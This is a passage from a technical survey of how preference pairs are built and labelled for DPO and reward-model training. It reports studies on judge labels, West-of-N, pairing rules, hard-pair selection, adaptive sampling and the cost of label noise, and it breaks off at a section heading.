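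Two of the four candidates came from a prompt asking for an extremely detailed response, which Cheng and colleagues had expected to improve them. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, Gemini rated the ordinary candidate better on 54.2 percent of prompts and the detailed one better on only 19.9 percent. Labels based on the prompt alone would have been wrong more often than right by Gemini's standard, so the researchers relied on the scores.

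DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on a Hong Kong benchmark from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of the drop from its pre-SFT average of 69.5. However, the rule on length made the model less likely to follow the benchmark's instructions, which ask for only the letter of the right option. The share of answers that complied fell from 70 percent after SFT to 10 percent after DPO. The preferred answer in every pair was the longer one, and the scoring formula didn't reward following such instructions.

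In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used rules to decide which judgements should come first. They started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they assembled six sets of ten passages, three with the passage that answers it and three without. Four language models answered from each set, giving 2,400 responses. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled whether each response attempted an answer and, if so, whether that answer was supported by the passages, correct and complete.

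If the passages contained the answer, the rules compared two responses in this order:

1. An attempt beats a refusal to answer.
2. An answer with full support in the passages beats one with less support.
3. A correct answer beats an incorrect one.
4. A complete answer beats an incomplete one.

The first question on which two candidates differed decided which was preferred. If the passages didn't contain the answer, only the first question counted, and the preference was reversed so that declining beat answering. The order of the questions reflects a value judgement, since it ranks a legally wrong answer that the passages support above a correct one that they don't.

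Comparing the four responses to each of 600 combinations of question and passages in pairs gave 3,600 comparisons. The rules produced a winner in 1,220, and the researchers discarded the other two thirds as ties. When they rebuilt the pairs with labels from other judges, 91.7 percent kept the same winner and only 1.2 percent reversed. Legal experts had written the questions and reference answers, but none checked the judges' labels, so the judges could all have made the same legal mistakes.

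Refusals are usually shorter than answers, which gave the model a misleading clue. Training an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on the original pairs raised its accuracy on the project's own test only from 59.3 to 61.9 percent. After the researchers rewrote responses to make their lengths more similar, accuracy reached 81.8 percent. The test labels came from the same judge and rules, so this result mainly measures how well the model learned the rules. On an independent test of yes-or-no questions about American housing law, further training on the legal pairs and a general dataset raised accuracy from 54.2 to 70.4 percent.

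### Executable checks and task metrics

Software can check some answers by running or verifying them, so nobody has to read them. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs, a compiler reports whether code is valid, and a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof. Running such a check usually takes very little compute, but someone has to write the tests or state the problem formally. A compiler accepts valid code that does the wrong thing, unit tests miss errors on inputs they don't cover, and a proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended.

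These checks usually output only pass or fail, so they can't rank two programs that both pass. If each candidate passes with probability $p$, the chance that a set of $N$ contains both a pass and a failure is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

A pass/fail check can rank a prompt's candidates only if at least one passes and at least one fails. With four independent candidates, the chance of this is 87.5 percent when half of all attempts pass, but only 34 percent when nine in ten do. Once more than half of a model's attempts pass, further improvement therefore reduces the share of prompts the check can label.

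A check can also reject a correct answer because of its format. Cheng and colleagues scored answers to the Hong Kong law questions with a program that required each response to begin with the letter of an option. Their larger model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 percent after preference training, and 29 of its 84 responses didn't begin with a letter. Malik and colleagues checked their mathematics items by hand because programs that extract final answers are unreliable.

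Cheng and colleagues later used automatic checks to correct what the judge-labelled pairs had not. In reinforcement learning, each response received the reward

$$R = m \cdot g \cdot (0.5\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{style}}).$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ measures whether the answer is right, and $r_{\text{style}}$ averages three measures of the response's length and reasoning. The format check $g$ is 1 or 0, and $m$ lies between 0 and 1 depending on whether the text is in the right language and script. A right answer with an $r_{\text{style}}$ of 0.6 scores 0.8 if $g$ and $m$ are both 1, 0.4 if $m$ is 0.5 instead, and 0 if the format is wrong. If the terms were simply added, a right answer could make up for using the wrong language. The larger model's benchmark average rose from 64.2 after DPO to 73.2, close to its 74.4 before SFT.

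Task metrics give a finer ranking than pass or fail but measure quality less directly. Many compare a response with a reference answer by counting shared words. If the reference is "The meeting starts at nine", the translation "The meeting starts at five" shares four of its five words, while "We begin at nine" shares two of four, so the sentence with the wrong time scores higher. Other metrics, such as the CLIP score in Calibrated Self-Rewarding, compare embeddings. Metrics suit tasks in which good outputs closely resemble the reference, so they are a poor way to rate advice about a presentation.

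### What users do

Users of a service often produce preference data without meaning to. The recommendation model discussed earlier learned from the products customers chose next, and forum readers rank answers with their votes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the LitBench benchmark, whose labels come from upvotes. These choices reflect what people wanted, but not why. A reader may upvote a comment because it is funny, and a comment posted early has more time to collect votes.

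Ivison and colleagues trained the same model on several such datasets. Training on 500,000 pairs from SHP's Reddit votes barely changed its average score, from 56.8 to 56.9. Training on Chatbot Arena votes improved instruction following, but the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. The researchers suggest that the volunteers preferred more toxic answers. Some may instead have preferred any answer to a refusal.

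Public voting also attracts spam. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used 155,577 votes from Arena, the platform formerly called Chatbot Arena, and a separate set of 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. To find out which votes were useful, they gave each pair $i$ a weight $w_i$ in the reward-model loss. They then calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's loss on a small, trusted target set, and adjusted the weights accordingly:

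$$w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

A pair that makes the model worse on the target set loses weight and can drop out. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change.

For questions on science, mathematics and programming, weighting the votes reduced the loss of a small reward model by 15 percent, to 0.578, so the loss without weights was about 0.68. A reward model that gave every pair even odds would have a loss of 0.693, so by this measure the model learned very little about judging technical answers from the unweighted votes.

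### Can a reward model label its own training data?

The West-of-N method that Pace and colleagues developed gives a reward model more training pairs without asking anyone for new labels. The name combines "best of N" and "worst of N", and the method has four steps:

1. Train a base preference model on the available human pairs.
2. Have the policy write $N$ responses to each new prompt, normally 64.
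3. Use the base model to find the best and worst response, which form a new pair.
4. Train a new reward model on equal shares of human and new pairs.

The base model compares two responses at a time, and a knockout tournament avoids running all 2,016 possible comparisons. In their main experiments, Pace and colleagues trained the base model on half of the human-labelled pairs. They took the prompts for the new pairs from the other half, so they could also test the effect of using that half's human labels instead.

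The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts with an 11-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how often the summary the reward model ranked highest out of 64 beat an ordinary summary from the SFT model. A separate model trained on other human labels judged these comparisons.

| Training data for the reward model | Agreement with human labels | Win rate of its chosen summaries |
|---|---|---|
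| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best response and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best and worst responses | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling two random responses made the reward model slightly worse, because the base model often ranked such pairs incorrectly. Pairing the highest- and lowest-ranked responses helped on both measures. Pace and colleagues report that West-of-N raised accuracy by up to about 2.3 percent, whereas earlier research found that doubling the human data adds about 1 percent. In their own experiments, West-of-N also matched or beat adding the other half of the human labels.

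The highest- and lowest-scored of many responses are easier to label correctly than two random ones. Suppose that the quality of responses follows a normal distribution and that the base model's score is this quality plus random error. If the model orders two random responses correctly 72.5 percent of the time, the responses it scores highest and lowest out of 64 will be in the right order more than 99 percent of the time, because the difference between them is so large that random errors seldom reverse it.

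Pace and colleagues prove a more cautious result. Let $P^*$ be the true probability that people prefer one response to another, and suppose the base model's estimate $P_\theta$ is never off by more than $\epsilon$. The base model selects the pair with the highest $P_\theta$, so for any other possible pair $(a,b)$, as $N$ grows without limit,

$$P^*(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) \;\ge\; P_\theta(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(a \succ b) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P^*(a \succ b) - 2\epsilon.$$

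If some possible pair has a winner that everyone would prefer, the label is right with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. This guarantees 80 percent accuracy when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, but only 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, when $\epsilon$ is 0.25. The bound on the error also has to hold for every pair, and a search through 64 responses tends to find those that the base model overrates most.

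The new labels contain no human judgement that the base model hadn't already learned. If that model wrongly scores long summaries higher, the best of 64 will tend to be long, and the new reward model will learn the same error from more examples. The method does add responses from the current policy. The human pairs came partly from other sources, and the policy assigned the West-of-N responses probabilities orders of magnitude higher. The new reward model is therefore trained on the kind of text it will later score.

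West-of-N may also benefit from the base model's design. A model that compares two responses can be more accurate than one that scores them separately, but PPO needs separate scores. On the Reddit summaries, the base model and the reward model trained with West-of-N both agreed with 72.5 percent of human labels. The accuracy gain over 70.9 percent could therefore come entirely from transferring the base model's ability to a reward model that scores responses separately. The higher win rate suggests that training on the policy's own responses also helped.

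The comparison with human data is therefore not a direct test of the labels, because the second half of the human data had human labels on older responses, while West-of-N had machine labels on new ones. To compare the labels alone, people would have to judge the same best and worst responses. The results show that a developer with some human pairs can gain as much from machine-labelled new responses as from more human labels on old ones. The gains were smaller when the base model was less accurate, as on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where it matched only 66.9 percent of human labels.

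When the procedure was repeated, with each new reward model serving as the next base model, the summaries the reward models chose kept improving, but the gains in agreement with the existing human labels shrank. Pace and colleagues attribute this to the reward models getting better at scoring the policy's own responses, which those labels don't cover.

### Human and synthetic datasets compared

Models trained on datasets labelled by machines have often been better than models trained on datasets labelled by people. The table shows each trained model's average score across six areas, from Ivison and colleagues' comparison of preference datasets.

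| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | User votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 |
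| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | User votes | 34,269 | 51.5 |

UltraFeedback beat the best human dataset by almost three points, but the two also differ in their prompts and responses. The two AlpacaFarm sets are a closer comparison. The set labelled by GPT-4 came out 0.7 points ahead, but it has twice as many pairs. Two of the 11 benchmarks also use an LLM judge, which may favour models trained on an LLM's preferences. HelpSteer did as well as HH with a seventeenth of the pairs. Like UltraFeedback, it has separate ratings for several qualities, so the form of the labels may matter more than whether a person supplied them.

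*Skywork-Reward-V2* combined human and machine labels to clean up 40 million existing pairs, of which it kept 26 million. In the first stage, people labelled a small set, and language models labelled a larger one, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples for each new pair. The team trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for more pairs like those the model got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

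The second stage needed no new human labels. The language models judged a pair again only if the reward model disagreed with its existing label. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, served as a further test.

In an experiment on the first round, filtering the added pairs with language models alone raised a reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models examples of human labels added 0.9 points compared with ordinary machine labelling.

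Human checking owed much of its value to the annotators' tools. The team compared three ways of working, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also machine-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the means to run code | 74.2 | +3.2 |

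Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and these sets gave results up to 0.6 points apart even before the new labelling. The 0.4-point gain from labels by unaided people is too small to distinguish from chance. The best labels came from people who looked up facts and had code run before deciding, so the results support careful checking more than human intuition.

The team also reused some of the 14 million discarded pairs. Where their checks indicated that the wrong response was marked as chosen, they swapped the two and trained on the pair. This raised the 8-billion-parameter reward model's average score over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

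Driss and colleagues treated human and machine labels as separate sources and learned how much weight to give each pair. They had Gemini 3 Flash label the same 155,577 pairs on which Arena users had voted, then trained reward models on mixtures of the two. With the learned weights, a mixture worked better than either human votes alone or all the labels weighted equally. The target set still had to come from a trusted source. For technical questions it contained 6,796 examples labelled by qualified people or checked against known answers, far fewer than the votes but about as many as some entire human preference datasets.

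## Which candidates should be paired, and when do extra pairs stop helping?

In several experiments, using one or two pairs of candidates that clearly differed in quality worked as well as using many pairs from the same ranking of a prompt's candidates, or better. Generating more candidates helped only up to a point, and pairing the best candidate with the worst gave poorer results when the set was very large than when it was small.

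Eight ranked candidates form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, but all of them share one prompt and each response occurs in seven pairs. DPO's margins show how much these pairs repeat one another. The margin between the first and third responses is the sum of two others:

$$\beta[\rho(y_1) - \rho(y_3)] = \beta[\rho(y_1) - \rho(y_2)] + \beta[\rho(y_2) - \rho(y_3)]$$

The seven margins between neighbours in the ranking therefore determine all 28.

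The pairs also differ in how reliable their labels are. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for West-of-N, that quality and the rater's errors follow normal distributions, and that the rater orders two random responses correctly 72.5 percent of the time. Four common pairing rules then give these results for eight candidates:

| Pairing rule | Average number of pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
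| Best with worst | 1 | 94% |
| Scores at least one standard deviation apart | 13 | 85% |
| All pairs | 28 | 72.5% |
| Neighbours in the ranking | 7 | 59% |

A minimum score gap, like the one in the Cantonese project, therefore gives fewer pairs but more accurate labels.

### Pairing rules in machine translation

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared several pairing rules on translations. They used neither human labels nor reference translations. Their ranking came from minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that samples several translations and picks the one most similar, on average, to the whole set. If $H$ is the set and $u$ measures similarity, the score of a translation $y$ is

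$$S(y) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y' \in H} u(y', y).$$

A consensus score averages each candidate's similarity to all the candidates, including a similarity of 1 with itself. For example, the candidates could be "The meeting starts at nine", "The meeting begins at nine" and "The meeting starts at five". If the first two have a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.6, and the second and third 0.5, the scores are 0.83, 0.80 and 0.70, so the candidate with the wrong time ranks last. The score penalizes mistakes that appear in few samples, but it would favor a mistake that appears in most of them. Random sampling suits this score better than beam search, because near-duplicate beams would raise one another's scores.

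The method takes a lot of compute because 32 samples require about a thousand comparisons for every sentence, each scored for similarity with BLEURT, a trained metric for translation quality. Yang and colleagues wanted a model that would produce translations of the same quality in one attempt, so they used the scores to build pairs for DPO. They trained BLOOMZ-mt, a 7.1-billion-parameter model, and tested it on Chinese-to-English news translation. The table gives BLEURT scores by pairing rule and number of candidates. Before training, the model scored about 60 with ordinary beam search.

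| Pairing rule | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best with middle, middle with worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Neighbours | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Every second, fourth or eighth candidate | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

With 32 candidates, training on the neighbour rule's 31 pairs per sentence barely improved the score, while training on a single pair of the best and worst translations raised it by more than three points. The neighbour rule uses only 31 of the 496 possible pairs, so the experiment doesn't test training on every pair, although the paper in one place describes the rule as including all of them.

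Translations that are adjacent in the ranking are hard to order correctly, and when each is paired with the next, their effects on training also cancel. The second-best translation is the rejected response in one pair and the chosen response in the next. At the first training step every pair has the same weight, so the effects on all the middle translations cancel exactly. Together, the pairs then only push the model towards the best translation and away from the worst, as a single pair of those two would.

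Yang and colleagues used BLEURT for both the labels and the test scores, which favours the trained model, and no people judged the translations. COMET, a separate metric, also rose in the main experiment, from 77.0 to 78.7. But with $\beta$ lowered to 0.1, which lets the model move further from its starting point, BLEURT reached 64.5 while COMET fell to 71.3 and the translations became repetitive.

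### The best and worst of many samples

For general conversation, developers often sample about five responses, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this still works with hundreds of samples, training four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback.

Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 23.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Training on pairs of the best and worst of five samples raised it to 45.2 percent. The win rate reached 46.9 percent with 20 samples, but fell to 43.0 percent with 60 and 42.0 percent with 400. None of the other three models improved steadily with more samples either.

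To find out why, the researchers drew 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. They picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. If the answers about the presentation averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the five intermediate ones would score about 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0. Seven responses form 21 types of pair, so the researchers built 21 datasets, one from each type, and trained all four models on every dataset, which took 84 training runs.

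The pair of $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$ did best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing the lowest-scoring response with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ raised the win rate from 43.1 to 48.1 percent, with the highest-scoring response chosen in both cases. A smaller set of runs with 400 samples gave the same picture:

| Rejected response | Highest score chosen | $\mu+2\sigma$ chosen |
|---|---|---|
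| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points. When the chosen response has the highest score, the differences between rejecting at $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$ and $\mu$ are mostly too small to matter. Training clearly does worse when the rejected response is either the worst of hundreds or almost as good as the chosen one. Even the weakest type of pair improved the model.

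Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of the most extreme pairs to overfitting, since these pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best win rates. They argue mathematically that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples, so the loss flattens and the model learns less from the pair. But this argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss in place of the policy's log-ratios. Those log-ratios are all zero at the start of training, so an extreme pair initially has as much weight as any other. It loses weight only if the policy quickly learns to distinguish its two responses.

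That is plausible, because the model writes a response as bad as the worst of 400 only about once in 400 attempts. Such a response may be cut off, garbled or in the wrong language. Learning to avoid these responses is easy and changes little about the model's usual answers. West-of-N got good results from pairing the best and worst of 64 responses, but it used these pairs to train a reward model, which also has to recognize unusual failures.

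### Does the chosen or the rejected response matter more?

In the table above, changing the rejected response from the lowest score to $\mu-2\sigma$ adds 7 to 11 points. With either rejected response, switching the chosen response between the highest score and $\mu+2\sigma$ changes the result by less than three points. But both of those chosen responses are very good, and in the larger experiment the win rate rose with the chosen response's score as long as the rejected one was at $\mu-2\sigma$. So a better chosen response helps once the rejected one is suitable. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* treats the chosen response as more important, while the results from pairs of larger and smaller models suggested that the quality gap matters, though its benefit levelled off.

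This suggests using extra samples only to find better chosen responses. Xiao and colleagues propose using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. Performance rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop after 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. For normally distributed scores, its average is $\mu-1.16\sigma$, but responses near $\mu-\sigma$ also worked well.

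Generating 80 times as many responses improved DPO's result by only about one to four points, depending on the baseline. With 400 samples and a rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$, DPO reached 49.1 percent. Xiao and colleagues got 45.2 percent from DPO with five samples. The SimPO paper had reported 48.2 percent for DPO with the best and worst of five, and 53.7 percent for SimPO itself.

A reward score is not the only way to select the rejected response. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, let the policy's own log-ratios decide. Each prompt has one fixed chosen response and several candidates for the rejected one. At each step, the method draws a candidate $y_i$ with probability

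$$w_i \propto e^{\beta\rho(y_i)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and log-ratios of +5, 0 and −10 for three candidates, the probabilities are 55, 33 and 12 percent. The most likely pick is a bad response that training has so far made more probable. Once training lowers its log-ratio enough, another candidate becomes the most likely pick, so the pairs change with the policy without requiring new responses.

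The main test used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses from different models for each prompt. The top-ranked response was always the chosen one in each pair. The table shows win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after SFT and preference training, averaged over three runs. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult questions from users.

| Rejected responses for each chosen one | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
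|---|---|---|
| One at random | 33.7% | 60.3% |
| Four, as separate pairs | 34.2% | 59.6% |
| Three at random, in one loss | 34.4% | 61.2% |
| One drawn by log-ratio | 35.8% | 63.8% |
| Three drawn by log-ratio, in one loss | 37.4% | 66.2% |

Turning one pair into four took four times as long to train and brought no clear gain. Extra rejected responses did help when the policy selected them and a single loss compared the chosen response with all of them at once:

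$$-\log \frac{e^{\beta\rho(y_c)}}{e^{\beta\rho(y_c)} + \sum_i e^{\beta\rho(y_i)}}$$

With one rejected response, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With several, the rejected response that the policy currently favours most has the largest effect, so easy ones don't dilute the training as they can in separate pairs.

When an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model wrote all the candidates, the advantage over one random rejected response shrank to less than a point on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, selection by log-ratio still gave 66.9 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for random selection. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates from a single model may vary too little for selection to help as much.

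A rejected response can also be too similar to the chosen one. The researchers copied each chosen response, swapped two tokens in the copy, and added it to the candidates. When they always used this copy as the rejected response, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1.1 percent. Training had to lower the probability of a text almost identical to the one it was meant to make more likely. The win rate was 23.6 percent with random selection from a set that included the copy, and 29.0 percent with selection by log-ratio. Near-duplicates from a beam search could cause a similar problem, so developers should remove them before forming pairs.

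### More pairs from a few sonnets

A small experiment with Shakespeare's sonnets shows how extra pairs can fail when there are few prompts. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters, to continue a sonnet from its first three lines. Shakespeare's continuation was the chosen response and one of the model's attempts was the rejected one. They scored the results with chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with the original on a scale from 0 to 100.

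| Source of the prompts | Pairs | chrF after DPO | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sonnets already used in SFT | 97 | 41.94 | +0.19 |
| Sonnets held back from SFT | 65 | 41.74 | +0.28 |
| The same held-back sonnets, with five rejected responses each | 325 | 41.46 | 0 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since they use the same 65 prompts and SFT model. Adding four more rejected responses for each sonnet removed the gain, and no checkpoint from that run beat the model it started from. Feng and Yang think the repeated prompts made training unstable. The 325 pairs contain only 65 different chosen responses, so the model saw each one five times per pass.

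This result is consistent with the Nectar experiment's finding that more rejected responses for the same prompt add little, but it would be weak evidence on its own. The researchers measured chrF on only 12 poems and used the same poems to pick the best checkpoint, which inflates small gains. When they repeated the generation with 20 random seeds, the SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28, as large as the biggest gain in the table. Its average was 41.86, which is 0.08 below the 41.94 in the first row. The score also depends on overlap with Shakespeare's exact wording, which is a poor measure of how good a continuation is.

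### Training on the most difficult tenth

Instead of adding pairs, a developer can discard most of them. Qi and colleagues selected the tenth of a dataset whose pairs were hardest for another model to distinguish, and training on it often worked better than training on the whole dataset. To measure difficulty, they used a Llama 3 model that had already been through preference training, with its SFT checkpoint as the reference. They calculated the margin $\beta[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)]$ for each pair and kept the tenth with the lowest values, including negative ones, where the model scored the rejected response above the chosen one.

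This is because the DPO gradient gives a large weight to pairs with a small margin. The calculation uses a different model from the one being trained, but three choices of model gave similar results, so pairs that are difficult for one model may be difficult for many. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which scored 2.6 percent before DPO.

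| Dataset | Most difficult 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Surprisingly, a random tenth of the pairs came within 1.3 points of the full dataset every time and beat it on Skywork, so most of the pairs were redundant for this benchmark, however one selected them. Choosing difficult pairs instead of random ones added about a point. The gain was within the margin of error on each of the four datasets, but it was positive on all of them. SDPO, a method that favours pairs with large margins, did no better than random selection on any of the four.

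Reward models gained less from the selection. A reward model trained on the difficult tenth of Skywork was right on 61.4 percent of reasoning items in RewardBench, compared with 63.4 percent for a random tenth and 83.5 percent for the full dataset. A developer who needs a reward model for mathematics or code should therefore not discard data this way. On SHP, overall accuracy rose from 62.8 percent with a twentieth of the pairs to 70.6 percent with a tenth and 71.1 percent with 15 percent, then stayed at about 70 percent up to the full dataset.

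Selecting a tenth of Skywork and training on it took 83 minutes, while training on all of it took 126. This saved only computing time, because every pair needed a label before the selection.

Qi and colleagues prefer pairs with small gaps, whereas Xiao and colleagues got poor results from them, but they measure different gaps. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, a small gap means that the reward model gives two responses almost the same score, so the label is unreliable and the difference is hard to learn. In Qi and colleagues' method, it means that a model's probabilities don't yet reflect the label, so even a pair with an obvious winner can have a small gap. The most useful pairs are probably those with a clear difference in quality that the policy has not yet learned, although a mislabelled pair would also have a small gap by Qi and colleagues' measure.

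### When to stop sampling

The number of samples can also vary by prompt. If the first few answers all score about the same, another 20 are unlikely to contain a much better one, but if the scores vary widely, it makes sense to continue. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu et al., 2025) turns this into a stopping rule that weighs the expected improvement from further samples against the compute they require.

The rule is simplest when the distribution $f$ of the reward scores is known. Let $c$ be the cost of one more response, in the same units as the reward. Sampling should stop as soon as the best score so far reaches the value $z^*$ at which one more sample would improve it by exactly $c$ on average:

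$$c = \int_{z^*}^{\infty} (r - z^*)\, f(r)\, dr$$

If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the cost is 0.1, $z^*$ is 0.9 above the mean, and reaching it takes 5.5 samples on average. The average rises to 9.6 samples if the standard deviation is 2 and falls to 3.2 if it is 0.5.

In practice the distribution is unknown and differs between prompts, so BEACON estimates it during sampling. It needs three responses to start. After each new one, it updates the best score $z_k$, the estimated mean $\mu_k$ and the estimated spread $\sigma_k$. Let $s_k$ be the distance of the best score above the mean, divided by the spread. Another response is worth generating as long as

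$$c < \sigma_k\, h_{n,k}(s_k).$$

Here $h_{n,k}$ is the highest cost at which another response would be worth generating after $k$ of at most $n$ samples, if the scores had a spread of 1. Its values come from a precomputed table. The search ends early if a response scores exceptionally well and runs longer if the scores vary widely.

With a limit of 32 samples, Qwen2.5-7B needed 7.8 on average for AlpacaEval 2. Its win rate was 33.5 percent, compared with 36.0 percent when it always generated 32. On mathematics problems, an average of 6.5 samples gave 54.0 percent accuracy and 32 gave 55.2 percent. Stopping early slightly lowers quality, but a developer can reduce the loss by setting a lower cost. The search can also take longer, because each response has to wait for the previous one to be scored. Generating four at a time made the search 2.3 times as fast for a smaller Llama model and raised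 the average only from 15.8 samples to 17.2.

Wan and colleagues also used the rule to make preference pairs. Over seven rounds of DPO on mathematics problems, pairs from adaptive sampling gave about the same accuracy as pairs from a fixed 16 samples, and the average number of samples fell as the model became more consistent. However, only the adaptive runs used reward scores adjusted for whether the final answer was right, for example by doubling a positive score for a correct answer and halving it for a wrong one. Better labels may therefore have made up for having fewer candidates.

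The stopping rule also depends only on the best response, while a pair needs a rejected one too. Results from Xiao and colleagues suggest this is a minor problem, since the worst of five samples worked well as the rejected response. A developer could take the rejected response from the first five samples and use the stopping rule only to determine how long to search for a better chosen response.

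## What happens to a model trained on wrong or biased synthetic labels?

Random labelling errors mostly make a dataset less informative, and adding more pairs can make up for them. Errors with a common cause, such as a judge's bias toward long answers, do more harm. The model learns the bias along with the judge's good judgements, and more pairs from the same judge only reinforce it. Two judges that are both right 75 percent of the time can therefore produce very different models.

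### What random errors cost

Suppose a developer has $n$ pairs of answers to worried users, each with one warm and one brisk answer, and correct labels would favour the warm one in a share $\frac12+\delta$ of pairs. If each label is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, this share becomes

$$p\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right) + (1-p)\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right) = \tfrac12 + (2p-1)\,\delta.$$

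If each of $n$ labels is correct with probability $p$, the errors multiply the measured preference by $2p-1$, while the random variation in the share of labels favoring one response stays at about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The labels therefore carry roughly as much information as $n(2p-1)^2$ correct ones. For example, 50,000 pairs labeled with 75 percent accuracy carry roughly as much information as 50,000 × 0.5² = 12,500 correctly labeled pairs.

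| Accuracy of the labels | Correct labels that 50,000 pairs are worth |
|---|---|
| 95% | 40,500 |
| 90% | 32,000 |
| 85% | 24,500 |
| 75% | 12,500 |
| 60% | 2,000 |
| 50% | 0 |

This idealized calculation assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled, that the errors are unrelated to the content, and that the preference is slight. If 90 percent of correct labels favoured the warm answer, the 50,000 pairs at 75 percent accuracy would be worth only about 5,400 correctly labelled ones.

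The formula also implies that a developer who can easily get new prompts and responses should spend money on labeling more pairs for training, rather than on collecting several votes for each pair. By the earlier estimate for Anthropic's HH data, one person is right 75.5 percent of the time and a majority of three about 85 percent. With 3,000 votes, labeling 3,000 pairs once each is worth about 780 correctly labeled pairs, while labeling 1,000 pairs three times each is worth about 490.

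DPO is somewhat resistant to random label errors. When the margin for a comparison reaches 1.39, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.2 in the gradient, and the same pair with its label reversed would have a weight of 0.8. If one label in five is wrong, the updates from four correct pairs cancel the update from one wrong pair, and the margin stops growing. This works only for features that many pairs share. A large model can also memorize individual pairs, including the wrong ones.

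Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, randomly reversed 20 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback. SimPO training with the original labels raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-corrected win rate from 17.1 to 32.1 percent. With the reversed labels, the win rate reached only 25.1 percent, so the errors eliminated nearly half of the gain. By the formula, the partly reversed dataset should still have been as useful as a correctly labeled one 36 percent of its size. Qi and colleagues found that training on a random tenth of a dataset often worked about as well as training on all of it, so a smaller effective dataset probably doesn't explain the whole loss. The rest may have come from the model memorizing the errors.

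### Why more data does not cure a shared bias

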